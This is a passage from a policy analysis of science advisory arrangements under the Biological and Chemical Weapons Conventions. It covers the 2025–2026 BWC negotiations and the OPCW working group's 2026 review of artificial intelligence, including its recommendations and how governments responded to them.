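The main worry about an open body is that governments will send diplomats and the discussion will drift away from science. Members could require technical qualifications, though a government would still choose its own expert. Supporters value the wider range of knowledge and the contacts that scientists from poorer countries would make. Those benefits depend on travel funding for scientists whose governments cannot pay.

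The hybrid meets the demand for participation while leaving the writing to a small committee. Forman and colleagues doubt that the large group could produce anything concise enough for policymakers, so they suggest that it score topics on criteria such as urgency and potential for misuse. The committee would then concentrate on the highest-scoring topics. They also recommend that governments find nominees through open calls to scientists, which would make the selection more transparent but leave it with governments.

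There is also disagreement about how to report dissent. The proposal requires the experts to agree on their advice by consensus and to include minority views. Forman and colleagues fear that governments would judge a dissenting view by the nationality of the scientist who held it, so they would report the disagreement without revealing nationalities. Speakers at an August 2026 event described by UNIDIR (2026) thought openly recording dissent could be more useful than hiding it. Recording dissent without nationalities would address both concerns, although delegates might easily guess who had objected in a committee of 25.

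Trapp does not endorse any of the three designs in his texts. He supports regular reviews, a wide range of participants, proper assessment and attention to cooperation, all of which fit the hybrid better than a small closed board. Hart and Trapp also suggested in 2011 that expert meetings could lead to decisions, if needed, at the yearly meetings of member states. They said little about the practical questions that now divide negotiators. They recognised that choosing experts and weighing dissent would be difficult, but did not propose rules for either, or say how large a body should be or who should pay for it.

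### The negotiations in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 Review Conference encouraged the working group to finish by the end of 2025, if possible, but the group missed that date. Delegates worked through a draft decision at the December 2025 session and ended with a colour-coded text, with green for what they had formally agreed and yellow for what they had agreed only in informal talks. Member states then scheduled three more sessions for 2026.

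Delegates made modest progress on the last day of the February session, according to CBW Events (2026), but were still discussing how to create temporary working groups. They settled this question in August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) also records agreement that each Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation and that the Review Group would report to members every year, so they would no longer have to wait five years for advice.

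The reports might still have to wait for a decision. In August the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, set aside two of the hardest issues, which were the roles of consensus in the new bodies and of the yearly meeting of member states. If that meeting cannot act on the reports, the problem that Hart and Trapp described in 2012 will remain. Delegates also disagreed over what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest, and only the United States opposed compromise wording on regional and gender balance.

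By the end of the August session, 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow. But agreement may be further off than it looks, because the remaining text includes the most divisive issues. Delegates have accepted the green passages only on the assumption that they will agree on the whole document, which also covers verification, sanctions and a trust fund for cooperation. A dispute over any of these could therefore stop the science body too. Iran and Russia had objected to the draft in recent sessions, and in August the United States also resisted several passages. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

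The working group's tenth and last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the next Review Conference is due in 2027. Meyer wants that conference to be able to put parts of the agreement into effect at once, because otherwise those parts might not take effect until the following conference, in 2032.

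## Artificial intelligence in the treaty reviews

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest technology reviewed under both treaties, and it changes faster than most. A working group under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) studied it for a year and reported in March 2026. The BWC had no such board, so science academies brought experts together for two days in 2024 to fill that role.

### Computing in Trapp's work

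Trapp has written mostly about chemistry and biology, and treats computing as a tool that speeds up both. In 2008 he cited automated screening as one reason toxic compounds were becoming easier to find. His 2011 report with John Hart covered data mining and bioinformatics (the use of computers to analyse biological data). A year later they wrote that biology was moving from describing living things towards predicting how they behave. Much of what AI now does for biologists and chemists is prediction of this kind.

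All of these texts, and Trapp's chapter on chemical and biological risks in the 2020 book *21st Century Prometheus*, came out before chatbots were in wide use. They contain tests that apply to a review of any technology. A good review works out the consequences for the treaty, weighs benefits along with dangers, includes industry and reaches people who can make decisions. Trapp developed these tests with other technologies in mind, so a verdict on the AI reviews based on them is an inference from his work, not his own opinion.

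### How the OPCW took up AI

According to the working group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the SAB noticed the subject early. In 2012 the board noted that databases of biologically active chemicals were growing. In its 2018 report, the board included a section on big data and AI and recommended further assessment, which led to a two-day workshop in June 2022. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the board advised the OPCW to follow AI-assisted chemistry closely and to consider "the opportunities it presents" as well as the risks.

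A full study began almost two years later. In April 2024 the Director-General invited ten outside experts to The Hague. *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025), a statement from two non-governmental organisations, names IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the companies involved. In July the Director-General announced a temporary working group. Before it started, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat for 190 people from governments, universities, the chemical industry and other organisations. Participants stressed that all regions should share in the benefits of AI (OPCW, 2025).

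The working group ran from January to December 2025, half as long as such groups often get. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and included people from the technology and chemical industries. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a member of the SAB, chaired it. The full group met three times in person and heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts. The European Union and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted the second meeting, in Shanghai. Such broad support is unusual in an organisation where disputes between governments have caused two Review Conferences in a row to fail.

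The group studied six technical areas, from planning chemical reactions to training inspectors. For each, members asked what AI had made possible, what still limited it, and what might speed up or slow down its use. They then asked what this meant for the treaty:

- What signs could reveal misuse?
- Which AI tools were ready for the OPCW to use?
- How would the chemical industry change?
- How might AI help or hinder verification?
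- Which existing safeguards could the OPCW build on, and how could it promote responsible use?

This second set of questions was a good way to avoid the purely descriptive reviews that Hart and Trapp had criticised. The group also used AI in its own work, as "a collaborative partner", and summarised its tools and approach in an annex.

### What AI changes for chemical weapons

Under the general purpose criterion, the ban covers poisons designed by computers as well as those designed by chemists. But AI may affect how quickly someone could make a weapon and whether anyone else would notice.

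The group found that AI already helps chemists propose new molecules, predict their properties and plan how to make them. Making highly toxic chemicals has traditionally required practical knowledge gained through long laboratory experience. Software can now supply some of that knowledge and shorten the planning. The group added that newer AI agents can pursue a broad goal through many rounds of design and evaluation with little human guidance.

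The best-known warning is an experiment that Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published in 2022. They altered a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. This shows how easily a computer can produce candidate agents. But as Trapp accepted in 2008, an army would still have to produce, store and spread the agent, and a longer list of candidates does not help much with any of that.

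Automated laboratories could matter more because they carry out physical work. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site run the experiment. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. The group cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. Automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but the group expects them to spread.

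Someone who orders experiments remotely may not need to buy chemicals or equipment, so the group warned that monitoring such purchases may give "only a partial picture". Trapp had a similar worry about microreactors in 2008, and it seems reasonable to extend it to cloud laboratories. But a cloud laboratory has an operator who receives every order and can keep a digital record of it. An operator who checks customers properly might spot a suspicious request that customs officers would not see.

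This gives companies a large part in prevention, much as McLeish and Trapp wanted in 2011. The group discussed measures providers could take, including checking who their customers are, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. It wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell chemical planning tools and to make those companies aware of the treaty.

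The weakness of this approach is that some of the tools are open-source and run on the user's own computer, where no company can check orders or refuse a customer. The group wants the OPCW to pay special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. Contacting their developers may influence the next version, but it will not affect copies people already have.

### Sixteen recommendations

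The table summarises the group's recommendations under the five headings that OPCW uses.

| Area | Number | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 2 | Keep assessing AI; follow automated laboratories through exercises and contact with developers |
| Outreach and engagement | 4 | Work with AI companies, chemists, journals and international bodies; draw up a list of warning signs of misuse |
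| Verification | 3 | Use AI to process declarations, find inconsistencies and help identify chemicals |
| Organisational readiness and training | 5 | Hire AI specialists; build simulations and a secure chatbot for staff; search for threats that the schedules miss |
| Capacity building | 2 | Train member states; pair countries that have advanced AI skills with those still developing them |

The review easily meets Trapp's test of weighing benefits as well as risks. Half of its recommendations call for the secretariat to hire AI specialists or to test and use AI tools, and only a few deal mainly with misuse.

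The proposal for declarations is one of the most practical. Software would turn members' old and new submissions into searchable text, translate them and extract the important data, and a human expert would check every record. Inspectors could then compare a plant's declarations over many years. This would support Trapp's 2012 proposal that inspectors judge whether what they see at a plant is consistent with the treaty as a whole. However, the software could not find a plant that a member had left out of its declarations.

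Information from outside the declarations could help with that. The group suggested that the secretariat analyse satellite images and other public data, partly to prepare inspections and keep inspectors safe. It also listed mining public data as a possible way to improve verification. This second use may be controversial. However easy AI makes the analysis, members would have to consent to it, as they would to the similar idea that Daoudi and colleagues raised in 2012.

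Another recommendation concerns the schedules, which Trapp thought could leave verification stuck in the past. Thousands of chemicals that resemble known warfare agents may be similarly deadly but fall outside current controls. The group wants the secretariat to explore using AI to map them, along with production routes that rely on unlisted ingredients. This would make the OPCW less dependent on governments to share what they know than it was before the Novichok additions of 2019. The results would need strict protection because they could also help someone evade the controls. Members would still have to decide what to do about each gap, and adding thousands of chemicals to the schedules would create the burden that the SAB warned against in 2008.

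The OPCW and its staff would carry out almost all of the recommendations. The pairing scheme is the only one that member states would develop jointly with the secretariat. None involves amending the schedules, changing what members declare or opening new kinds of site to inspectors. That makes the advice easier to adopt, since earlier proposals for such changes usually stalled. It also leaves some difficult questions about the treaty for later. For example, members may disagree about which government should monitor an experiment that a customer in one country orders from a laboratory in another.

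The AI group's presentation to member states, OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls the analysis "policy-neutral" and leaves political considerations to the Director-General and governments. That division of work is sensible, but scientists can still advise on what the treaty's terms should cover, as the SAB did when it recommended reading "by synthesis" broadly to include biological processes. On Trapp's test of assessing consequences for the treaty, the AI group did well on the practical work of verification and less well on members' obligations.

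The choice of technical areas also largely left out the ways AI could help a weapons programme outside the laboratory. The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic programme on chemical and biological weapons, raised this in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention* (2025), a statement to the treaty's annual conference. It pointed out that people now use AI for planning, transport and logistics, and argued that the implications for chemical weapons therefore extend well beyond the laboratory. This fits Trapp's 2008 account of a weapons programme, in which finding the chemical is only the first step. The working group did consider drones and the analysis of public data, but mainly as help for inspectors.

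### What governments did with the report

Governments received the report before the SAB had formally adopted it. On 10 March 2026, the Director-General told the Executive Council that the text was already on the OPCW's website but still needed the SAB's adoption and then his endorsement (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). The SAB had scheduled its next session for 5 to 8 May (OPCW, 2025), so publishing early let governments start on the subject two months sooner.

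The council discussed AI that same week under an agenda item on emerging technologies. Eighteen delegations spoke, one of them for the whole European Union, but the council took no decision under that item (OPCW, *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council*, 2026). The review had therefore reached people with the power to decide, which was another of Trapp's tests.

The statements were mostly favourable. In *Statement of the European Union*, Attas (2026) welcomed the report, called for experts to assess AI continuously and offered more funding. India (2026) was more reserved, taking note of the recommendations and stressing cooperation in the peaceful uses of science, without discrimination between countries. Developing countries have raised the same concern under both treaties, which may explain why the group included training and partnerships as well as controls.

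As with earlier reviews, the OPCW moved fastest on measures it could take itself. The SAB advised in May 2024 that the secretariat should have AI experts available, according to OPCW (2024). By March 2026 the OPCW had created a post for an AI adviser, which Korczynski (2026) welcomed on Germany's behalf in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*. In 2025 it had also introduced an AI-supported system that scans scientific publications, patents and news for technology that might be useful to inspectors.

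### A trial run for the biological treaty

The BWC exercise took place in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. The InterAcademy Partnership, the network of science academies, organised it with the US National Academies. Thirty-eight technical experts from 32 countries acted as a scientific advisory body for the treaty, with AI as their test topic. They considered how AI might affect both biosecurity and international cooperation, so the exercise followed Hart and Trapp's advice to look for opportunities as well as dangers.

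The experts began with a general discussion and then split into two smaller groups. They did not try to agree on recommendations, but their main conclusion about procedure was that the treaty needs a continuous process for following AI and its effects on biology, rather than a single meeting or a background paper every five years (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024).

The exercise showed that scientists from many countries could discuss a difficult new subject together in the role of treaty advisers. This is useful evidence against the fear that a BWC body would be unworkable, but the experts had an easier job than a real body would. They did not have to settle the wording of advice by consensus or decide how to report a minority view, which are among the problems that have divided BWC negotiators, and no government had to respond.

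The meeting's size is also relevant to those negotiations. It had 38 people, more than the 25 in the proposed Reporting Committee but far fewer than there could be in a Review Group open to all 189 member states. Dividing into smaller groups worked for two days of discussion in Trieste, but it would be harder for a group several times as large to do the same and still produce short, clear advice.

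The exercise could not pass Trapp's last test. Its organisers could publish a report and send it to diplomats, but nobody under the BWC was responsible for responding. By contrast, the OPCW's Director-General requested the working group's advice, and its council discussed the result within days of publication.

### Keeping up with AI

Hart and Trapp estimated in 2012 that an innovation took a decade or less to come into general use, but AI chatbots took far less. AI companies released several generations of models in the more than three years between the SAB's advice of February 2023 and the Executive Council's discussion in March 2026. The working group held regular online meetings until November 2025 to keep up with new developments and drafted its report in December, about three months before governments debated it.

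The experts caused little of this delay. The working group did not start for nearly two years, but it finished its study in one year. The discussion in Trieste lasted two days, but two and a half years later BWC members were still negotiating over who should carry out the continuous review that participants had asked for. Giving experts less time would therefore save little and would probably make their advice worse. Starting sooner and having a body ready to act on the results could save more time.

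The working group likewise concluded that no single assessment of AI could remain sufficient. Its first recommendation was for the OPCW to continue the work through its own staff, meetings of experts, smaller groups under the SAB or some combination of these, but the group did not choose between them. The choice matters because of Hart and Trapp's distinction between monitoring and assessment. Software can find new papers and patents within days, but people still have to work out whether a discovery affects the treaty.

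Short interim reports can help. The working group published a summary of each meeting about two or three months afterwards, so governments could follow its thinking before the final report. OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025), for instance, appeared in September after a meeting in late June. A standing group could send governments brief assessments in the same way.

The OPCW's Executive Council can already consider such assessments. It met in July and October 2025 and in March 2026, so members could respond to a development in AI within months rather than wait for the next Review Conference, due around 2028.
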